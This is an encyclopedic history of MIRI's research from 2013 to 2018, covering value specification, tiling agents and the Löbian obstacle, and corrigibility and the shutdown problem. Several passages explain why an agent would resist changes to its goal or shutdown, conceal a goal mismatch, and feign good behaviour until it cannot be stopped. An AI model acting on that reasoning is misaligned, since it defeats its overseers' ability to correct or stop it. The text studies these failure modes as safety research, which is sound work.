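# MIRI's Turn to Agent Foundations and Corrigibility, 2013 to 2018

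## MIRI and the problem of specifying values, 2000 to 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works only on what happens to people if someone builds a machine much more intelligent than they are. Between 2013 and 2018 its researchers mostly wrote mathematics. They studied how an ideal reasoner could trust a more capable successor, how it should make decisions, how it should treat mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and how it might accept correction from its makers. From 2014 MIRI called most of this research agent foundations. In its early years, the institute had instead regarded writing down good goals as the hard part, which is the obvious task if the danger is a powerful machine with bad ones.

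Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the day as 27 July. Two months earlier Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, had published a text on building a "transhuman" AI. MIRI recalled in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders first hoped to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that the institute turned to the safety problem around 2003. But *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated benevolence as something that designers would have to build in. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving machine that benefits humanity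 and continues to do so as it rewrites itself. The institute's founding premise was that somebody should create such a machine, and Yudkowsky usually meant that the institute should do it.

### Agents and their goals

An agent, in MIRI's usage, is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can rank outcomes. Since an agent seldom knows for certain where an action will lead, it weights the number of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

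EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, U is the utility function and EU is the expected utility. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose U counts only paperclips, Yudkowsky's usual example of a worthless goal. One action yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise none. The second has an expected utility of 150, compared with 100 for the first, so the agent chooses it.

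Maximising expected utility is a standard for judging decisions, and nobody at the institute thought that real minds perform this sum over every outcome. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, called maximising expected utility the consensus recommendation for choice under uncertainty, and added that a reasoner with limited computing power cannot do this in full.

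In this model, an agent has reason to resist changes to its goal. The paperclip agent will make a million paperclips if left alone, and none if its makers change its goal to staples. It rates both futures by its current utility function, so allowing the change scores zero. If resisting has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the change, it has an expected score of 100,000. Ill will and fear of death play no part in the calculation. Steel, energy and money also raise the expected score, as they would for an agent whose goal was to make staples or cure diseases. An agent with almost any goal therefore has reasons to acquire resources, keep running and preserve its goal.

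The argument does not apply to every system. An agent that gives its highest utility to being switched off has no reason to stay on. The argument also assumes a system that ranks distant outcomes and acts on the ranking, which many AI programs do not do.

The prospect of superintelligence turned this from a curiosity into a worry. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of 2014 adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent system as one "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". If such a system had the wrong goal, its makers could not expect a second attempt. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm concluded, as the institute had long held, that people should give the machine the right goals before it improves itself beyond their control, and that it is difficult to specify what people want.

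### Why a plausible goal goes wrong

Value specification is the problem of stating the goals a system ought to have, or getting the system to learn them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, to show why a sensible-sounding goal is not enough. The pump contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs by some physically possible route.

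"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user in a wheelchair wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user scans a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air, which satisfies the instruction. If the user adds a rule against scattering the building's materials, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

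The pump has a Regret Button as a safeguard, and its makers gave a huge penalty to any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a flaming beam kills the user before he can reach the button. This outcome avoids the penalty just as well as one in which he is content and doesn't want to press it.

Each patch closes one route and leaves the others open, and nobody can list all the routes in advance. A human rescuer needs no such list, because he cares about everything else at stake, such as whether the person he is saving is hurt or terrified, or whether a neighbour dies in the attempt. Yudkowsky concluded that the only safe wish-granter is one that shares all the wisher's criteria for judging the result. He framed this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. The description of a person's values is finite, because a brain is finite,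 but it is not short. *Complexity of value*, a later article on the explanatory site Arbital, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves and argues that no one could encode it in a page of program code. It concedes that a firm proof of the thesis would require a settled account of what moral claims are.

The thesis is about how much a goal must contain. It leaves open whether a clever machine could work out what people value. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 to stress this, because critics had read him as saying that a machine could not.

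In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines could learn their goal from examples. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and posture, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a mailing-list post, reproduces Yudkowsky's reply that a euphoria drug would satisfy this goal, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He added that the machine would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight, which would make a long record of good behaviour weak evidence of a good goal.

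Yudkowsky returned to the case in *Magical Categories* (2008), replacing the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligent recogniser would discriminate better than any human and would not mistake a tiny smiley face for a happy person. He also said that he had moved on to other proposals. His reply is fair on recognition, but he does not address the drug, which puts real smiles on real faces. He also assumes that the training examples single out the category the trainers had in mind. Many different categories can agree on every example in a training set and differ on cases the trainers never thought to include.

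A goal that captured nearly everything humans value might still fail. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost all of human morality except boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether anything had been discovered or anyone loved. He claimed that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, though not that every omission would be.

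Yudkowsky foresaw the objection that a superior mind would notice the defect and repair it. He replied that noticing a defect requires a standard, and that the standard by which endless repetition looks like a defect is in human brains. A mind without that standard would have no basis for correcting itself. He also expected the complaint that it is provincial to demand a future on human terms, and answered that the wish for strange and varied civilisations is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser would not share. These replies are good if a single agent with a fixed utility function determines the future. The essay does little to establish that premise, and Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence would take him through three quarters of his earlier posts. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is more measured. It argues that the problem has a solution, though not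 a simple one, and that a wise designer would have the machine learn human values in detail and inherit them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

By then Yudkowsky had already proposed a goal for the first Friendly AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his decision without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and then extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that the AI act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together, wherever those improved wishes agree.

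In the proposal, spread measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle measures how far it contradicts itself, and distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is today. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear wish in a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also made it easier to forbid than to command. For example, if our wiser descendants would inexplicably love cheesecake, the machine should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the young AI would leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

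The essay describes a target, but refers to the step that would compute it from facts about human brains only as "something complicated". Yudkowsky knew how much he was leaving out. He warned readers that arguing about what the machine should do was easy, fun and a distraction from the technical work, and that without that work nobody's good intentions would affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky's list of the work that Friendly AI required is the best evidence of what the institute believed in 2004. Its builders had to keep a well-specified goal fixed while the system modified itself, choose something nice for the system to do, and design a framework for the goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. He thought the first task "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He placed the second midway in difficulty and proposed coherent extrapolated volition as his answer to it.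 He called the third the hard part, and illustrated it with a machine that fills the solar system with records of its own reward and another that fills it with smiley faces.

So goal stability, which MIRI would later discuss as part of reflective stability, was on the list nine years before it became a main topic. Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, had joined the list by 2010, when Yudkowsky wrote a long paper proposing a new decision theory. In 2011, a paper by Peter de Blanc expressed a toy version of the self-modification problem mathematically, as MIRI noted in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). However, a problem that Yudkowsky had rated as straightforward in 2004 had become MIRI's model example of an unsolved problem by 2013.

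### The turn to mathematics in 2013

For several years the institute had divided its attention between research, an annual conference named the Singularity Summit, and training in rational thinking. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the money would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". Singularity University also wanted to end the confusion between the two organisations' names, and in January MIRI (2013) announced its new name. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training.

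In April, MIRI (2013) planned to do less public outreach that year and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It separated philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which were too confusing for anyone to state precisely yet, from mathematical problems that could already be stated. Its example of a mathematical problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that arises when a system relying on formal proof tries to trust a modified version of itself. MIRI hoped that philosophy problems would eventually become mathematical, as the idea of information did through Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

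The reasons that MIRI gave for starting with the mathematics were mostly practical:

- Good philosophical and strategic research was hard to buy, because few people could do it and newcomers had little written work to learn from.
- MIRI thought that it had an advantage in Friendly AI theory, on which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone.
- A mathematician could take up a crisp problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. Within hours of MIRI's posting a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on it.

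The draft came out of a week-long workshop in November 2012, where Yudkowsky worked with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two participants from Google (MIRI, 2013). MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each. The April post does not rank the mathematical problems above human values in importance. MIRI chose them because it could state them, fund work on them and interest outsiders in them. The argument that theory has to come first had not yet appeared in that form. Muehlhauser told supporters in his newsletter, *Greetings from The Executive Director*, that the institute had wanted this transition for roughly a decade.

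The institute kept a weaker form of its ambition to build the machine. When it revised its bylaws in early 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky compromised on a mission that included, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped that it would not be necessary. Yudkowsky was blunter in an October conversation, published as a transcript in MIRI (2014). He said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it", though not necessarily in MIRI's basement. He had little hope for a plan to hand safety results to some careless project thirty years later. Muehlhauser also argued that technical work attracted exceptionally able people, who might then think about strategy as well, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design the system.

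Their guests were sceptical. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job and that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical work designers did, the later they could add safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked why including an opaque statistical vision system should make a larger AI dangerous. Yudkowsky conceded that he would accept such a component in a Friendly AI if it only supplied information and made no decisions about policy. He worried about the part of a system that rewrites the system, because a single error there could distort the purpose of every later version.

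## Self-modifying agents and the Löbian obstacle, 2013

An agent that maximises paperclips has reason to stop its makers from changing its goal, and it has the same reason not to change that goal itself. MIRI's standard illustration was Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that he would kill if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die. He would be content with the killings afterwards, but he judges the pill by the values he has now.

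An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its present goals and ways of reasoning even when it could rewrite itself. In its 2018 research update, MIRI counted the Gandhi argument among its early contributions because it suggests that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory, given that a machine with good goals would have a motive to keep them.

The argument holds only if the agent foresees what the change would do and scores the result by its present utility function. An agent that scored each option by the function it would have afterwards would adopt one that gave every outcome the highest possible score. An agent may also give up its goal in a trade. If a rival will make a billion paperclips on condition that a paperclip-maximizing agent switches its goal to staples, accepting may lead to more paperclips than refusing.

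An agent with a motive to keep its goals can still fail to keep them. Gandhi could mistake the pill for aspirin and swallow it. If a system becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself many times, its programmers can inspect only the first version, and the goals of the last depend on whether every version in between judged its successor correctly. MIRI therefore put great weight on how a system reasons about its own rewrites.

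When Yudkowsky announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff, he said that no significant part of the total risk of catastrophe should arise independently each time an AI rewrites itself. If each rewrite had a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a small independent risk every time. A mathematical proof does not, because it is as reliable as its axioms, and axioms that are true for the first rewrite are true for the ten-thousandth. Yudkowsky added that the early rewrites would happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to apply. He said he was not seeking a feeling of absolute safety.

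### An agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with an agent that reasons only by proof. The agent has a goal, G, and a formal theory, T. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, such that a computer can check whether any given text is a valid proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is the standard example. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G:

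T ⊢ (b → G)

A tiling agent approves the construction of successors like itself, which approve successors in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* gives a toy example. An agent must answer a hard mathematical question and design a successor, which answers a harder question and designs its own successor, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. The reward is the number of correct answers. The first agent cannot solve all the questions in advance, so it has to hand over to a successor whose answers it does not know.

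Suppose the agent considers building a successor that uses the same theory and rule. It can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if there is a proof in T that the action leads to G. It must then get from "there is a proof in T that the action leads to G" to "the action leads to G".

If the agent knew which action its successor would take, it could find the proof itself and the problem would disappear. But an agent that can work out all of its successor's decisions in advance gains little by building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve the successor without knowing its particular actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. For example, someone who could foresee a chess champion's every move would play as well as the champion, but a much weaker player can still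 be confident that the champion will win. This kind of reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself is called Vingean reflection, and MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section on it.

### Löb's theorem

The step from "provable" to "true" is what a formal theory cannot supply about itself. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", and ⊥ for a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove that it is consistent:

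If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, is more general. A theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for those statements φ that it can already prove:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, ⊥. "T is consistent" means "T does not prove ⊥", which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved that, T would also prove ⊥, by Löb's theorem.

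The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T can prove that it proves line 1, and provability carries over from premises to conclusions.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the same property.
4. □L → □□L, because T can check proofs.
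5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, because line 7 is a proof of L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

For the agent, φ is "the successor's action leads to G". Löb's theorem implies that the agent can infer that an action is good from its successor's proof only if T already proves that the action is good. To approve the successor in the obvious way, the agent would therefore have to do all of its successor's work first. The designers cannot solve this by adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ, with □ referring to T itself, because Löb's theorem would then make every φ provable, including contradictions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

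### Ways round the obstacle

A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T+1 be T together with the axioms that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 extend T+1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T+100 can approve a successor that uses T+99, which can approve one that uses T+98. After a hundred generations the chain reaches T and stops. Even an agent that used a theory containing every level T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on would have to give its successor some particular level, and the chain from there would again be finite.

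The successors can also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player provably always wins in the end. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any particular height but cannot prove it for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that its own theorems are true can prove it for all heights. A chain of agents meant to grow more capable would lose results of this kind at every step.

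Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the decline in strength. In the first, T₀ asserts that T₁ is sound, T₁ asserts that T₂ is sound, and so on without end, and all the theories are equally strong. The simplest version fails because raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. T₀ would therefore prove its own soundness and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. To prevent this, they made Tₙ assert the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory. Each theory can check its own n by calculation and so prove that its successor is sound. None can prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so the index-raising argument no longer works.

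The construction is consistent, but T₀ proves that the guard must fail somewhere, which means that it proves ZF to be inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician believes this, and an agent that believed it would be a poor model of an ideal reasoner.

The second construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ to the theory. It stands for some whole number, and the theory does not settle which. For every statement φ there is a new axiom:

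κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1])

Here □ refers to the enlarged theory itself, and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 in place of κ. The axiom lets a reasoner move from "provable" to "true", but κ drops by one each time. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the axioms hold when κ is 5, then every theorem holds when κ is 5, which is what the new axioms require when κ is 6. By induction, the theory is sound for every value of κ.

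A successor can now prove that an action is safe for κ steps, and its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ−1 steps. Parent and successor use the same theory, so the successor's theory is no weaker than its parent's. An outside observer knows that κ can be arbitrarily large, and can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. But it is unclear what κ means to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in it. MIRI developed the idea further, and noted in review papers published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that Fallenstein and Soares had presented a peer-reviewed version at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. Later work carried the idea into HOL, a program for checking proofs.

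The workarounds raised a different worry, which MIRI called the procrastination paradox. In an endless chain of agents, one agent must eventually press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. If the agents use the guarded theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, the first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts the second agent's proofs, the first agent concludes that somebody will press the button later in either case, and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

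So a scheme can permit too much trust as well as too little. The guarded theories are consistent, but they prove false statements, and here a false theorem makes the plan fail. Parametric polymorphism avoids this problem because each act of trust lowers κ by one. An agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it cannot prove that a later agent will press the button by relying on an endless line of successors. Since the theory is sound, any proof that a later agent will press the button is correct.

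Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that treated itself as part of the world and judged all its actions by one standard, which they called the naturalistic principle. They rejected an easier solution that treated changes inside the computer as different in kind from actions in the world. Its rule would require an outward action to provably lead to G, and an internal change to provably leave an agent that follows the same rule. The parent would then never need to conclude that its successor's proofs are true. But such an agent might build an outside device that changed its code in a way the rule forbade, and even adding a new processor means bringing a piece of the world inside the agent.

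### Probability and limited computation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made much less progress on agents that are uncertain what their actions will lead to, as real agents usually are. New information can overturn a good conclusion based on probability, whereas a logical proof stays valid whatever else one learns. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers a coin toss that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, so the agent should take it, unless it learns that the coin has landed tails.

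This broke one of the paper's designs, in which an untrusted component suggests proofs and a small trusted one checks them. In logic, an untrustworthy suggester can do little harm, because withholding a proof only leads the agent to do nothing. When the agent reasons with probabilities, the suggester can do harm by withholding the fact that the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked around the problem by requiring the successor to observe every relevant variable before acting, but such an agent cannot assign a probability to anything it has not yet observed.

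They also lacked a satisfactory rule for an agent with limited computing power, which cannot find the best of all possible actions. If the agent accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 2 × 10¹⁵, it could pass up an action that guarantees 10¹⁶ and choose a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of that result, a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units of value, because the lottery's expected score is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had designed a theoretical self-rewriting machine, had used a rule that replaces the current plan with a better one. If an asteroid threatens the earth, an agent with a careless version of this rule might adopt a plan that saves a thousand people and then shuts the agent down, because that is better than doing nothing. It would then never look for a plan that saves everybody.

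Probability did offer a way to weaken the demand for self-trust. Löb's theorem is a relative of Tarski's theorem, which says that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. A sentence that says "I am not true" would be true if and only if it was not. In a draft of June 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz replaced truth with a probability function, P, which the language can also talk about. They required P to describe itself almost perfectly:

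If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P must give the sentence "my probability is less than one half" a probability of exactly one half. If P gave it less, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If P gave it more, P would assign probability 1 to the sentence being false, which is also a contradiction. P assigns probability 1 to the sentence's probability being within any given positive distance of one half, but leaves uncertain which side of one half it falls on, and this small uncertainty removes the paradox.

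Christiano and his co-authors proved that such functions exist. They did not give a practical way to compute one, and no one had explained how an agent should use one to make decisions or approve successors. It was also unclear how much information P could encode about the principle it satisfied. Researchers still did not know how to build a probabilistic agent that could tile.

### Would a real system reason by proof?

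Yudkowsky accepted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by comparing the problem to chess. A recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, but he argued that someone who could not give even that recipe would be confused about the game. He thought that being unable to solve the simplified problem of self-modification showed a similar confusion, though he admitted he could not be certain the analogy held.

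One participant in the discussion under the announcement doubted that the paper's model was especially relevant. He said he could as easily model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and suggested that there might be 10¹⁰ models as plausible as MIRI's. Yudkowsky replied that a formal attempt lets people say exactly what it fails to do, and why. His example was the problem with probability, which nobody could have described without first having a scheme that worked for logic. This is a good defence of the paper as a first step, but it does little to show that the next steps would lead to the systems people were going to build. Yudkowsky agreed that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would bring a Friendly AI closer.

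Jacob Steinhardt pressed the objection later in 2013, in an online exchange with Benya Fallenstein, who worked on the problem for MIRI. He argued that people reason fairly reliably about their own and others' future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. He also had experience of program verification, where researchers prove useful facts about complex software although no method works for every program. He argued that a self-modifying system could restrict itself to changes that are easy to analyse, for example by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking every transition between them. Or it could accept any change that came with a proof of safety.

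Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from Steinhardt's last suggestion, that a system would be safe if it accepted only changes with a proof of safety. That inference assumes that whatever the system proves is true, and the system cannot assume this about itself. She asked him to consider the millionth version of an AI, designed by the 999,999th, which is far more intelligent than any human. People checking the first version cannot study the millionth in detail, so they have to argue that each version builds only safe successors and that the last one must therefore be safe. The first version needs the same general argument about its own successors, and verification tools that track what each variable in a program does would not supply it.

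Steinhardt still wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle would trouble a real system, and he said that every example he knew from AI and verification suggested it would not. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but she could not write down a general AI that ran into the problem, because nobody could write down a general AI. They eventually identified where they disagreed. Fallenstein did not think that ordinary human reasoning could be used to safely approve billions of changes to a mind, and formal proof was the only method she knew that might work. Steinhardt thought it likely that some more human-like form of reasoning could be safe enough and would not be subject to Löb's theorem.

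Fallenstein was right that Steinhardt's scheme used the step that Löb's theorem forbids. But her case for why this mattered assumed that an AI would improve itself through a very long series of rewrites and need near-certainty about each one. She supported that assumption with an informal argument and no evidence. AI developers have since turned to training large neural networks, and nobody can yet state the goals of such a network precisely enough to prove that a successor shares them. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists as typical failures loops in which a system confirms its own mistakes, the decay of models trained on their own output, and a loss of variety. None of these failures involves proof, though all involve a system that judges its own changes poorly.

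### The problem after 2013

In the same 2018 update, Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, reported that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not putting much time into writing papers. The paper does not seem to have appeared. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which requirements the solution met. Meeting them all together is the difficult part, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already had constructions that satisfied some but not others.

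In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to prove this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and reached a positive result for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. They may also be a human and an AI, in which case whether the AI will let people correct it becomes a question of whether it trusts them.

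Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. Such an agent has no obvious need to modify itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, covering every observation it might make. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards an agent only for its behaviour and not for its inner workings. This follows almost immediately, because for every policy that includes self-modification there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and a fair world rewards the two equally. But the result fails the Vingean principle, because a single calculation settles everything in advance and no agent is trusting another.

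The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination failures. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. The paper first proves a tiling theorem by assuming that such traps do not arise. It calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

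In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. An action might modify the agent so that it later makes a particular choice.

1. By a fairness assumption, this is worth the same as a harmless look-alike action now, together with that choice later.
2. It is therefore worth no more than the best possible pair of a present action and a later choice.
3. The agent assumes that the best pair is worth no more than the best present action followed by whatever choice completes the best pair, even though it does not know which choice that is.
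4. It also assumes that its later self, following its ordinary rule, will make that choice. Since it is certain that it will follow the rule, it can drop the condition, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The self-modification is therefore never strictly better. The agent has not predicted its later choice, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. The theorem covers only modifications that fix a single later choice and trigger no further modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by self-improvement.

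The third step also makes a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. It plays much the same role as the principle "whatever T proves is true" in the 2013 paper, which Löb's theorem prevented the logical agent from proving. The probabilistic agent may hold its counterpart without contradiction, but their theorem doesn't show how a reasoner with limited computing power would come to hold it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned, apparently unreviewed notes, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by a small amount, the conclusion is off by no more than that amount. The error must still shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and it must do so for every modification at once.

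Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches, and think a more realistic theorem would need a theory of reasoning under limited computation. They would start from logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Demski and Martín Soto had already tried to combine it with updateless decision theory, but the resulting decision theory was not very good and did not produce a tiling theorem. A logical inductor's early beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has not yet had time to think, so an agent that always did what it would have wanted at the start would be acting on poor beliefs.

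## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem, 2014 to 2017

A reflectively stable agent would try to keep its goals unchanged each time it rewrote itself. Its designers would want this if the goals were right, but the agent would also try to preserve a small mistake in them, and MIRI's work on value specification gave strong reasons to expect a mistake in any first attempt.

Suppose programmers want a machine to maximise one utility function, U*, but write down a different one, U. An intelligent enough machine might work out that they meant U*, but it would have no more reason to switch than the paperclip agent had to make staples. It would have a reason to hide the difference, and perhaps to pretend to pursue U* until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this scenario a treacherous turn.

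MIRI concluded that designers needed an agent that would let them correct it even when its goals were wrong. In October 2014 it released a paper on this problem by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, and in *New paper* (2014) it announced "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Its research agenda of the same year listed the subject under error tolerance.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though its goals would by default lead it to resist. Such an agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds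 other agents, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too. Soares and his colleagues thought that failing to make an agent corrigible was reason enough to abandon a project.

Soares and colleagues objected to one obvious remedy, which is to penalize the agent for lying, blocking the off switch and so on. They argued that an agent that expects to gain by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the definition of lying does not cover. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compared adding penalties to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, and wanted a design in which such incentives never arose.

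Another remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns the goal from people. "Corrigibility" gives the example of an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be interested to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers' mistake is in the rule it learns from.

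### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied the crudest correction, a button that tells the agent to stop. They did not expect anyone to control a real machine with such a button. They wanted a small model in which they could state the problem exactly. The programmers have a normal goal, N, which may contain errors, and a shutdown goal, S, which rewards stopping safely. They must combine the two into one utility function, U, that meets five requirements:

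1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The simplest combination uses S if they press the button and N otherwise. Whether it works depends on how many points S gives for shutting down.

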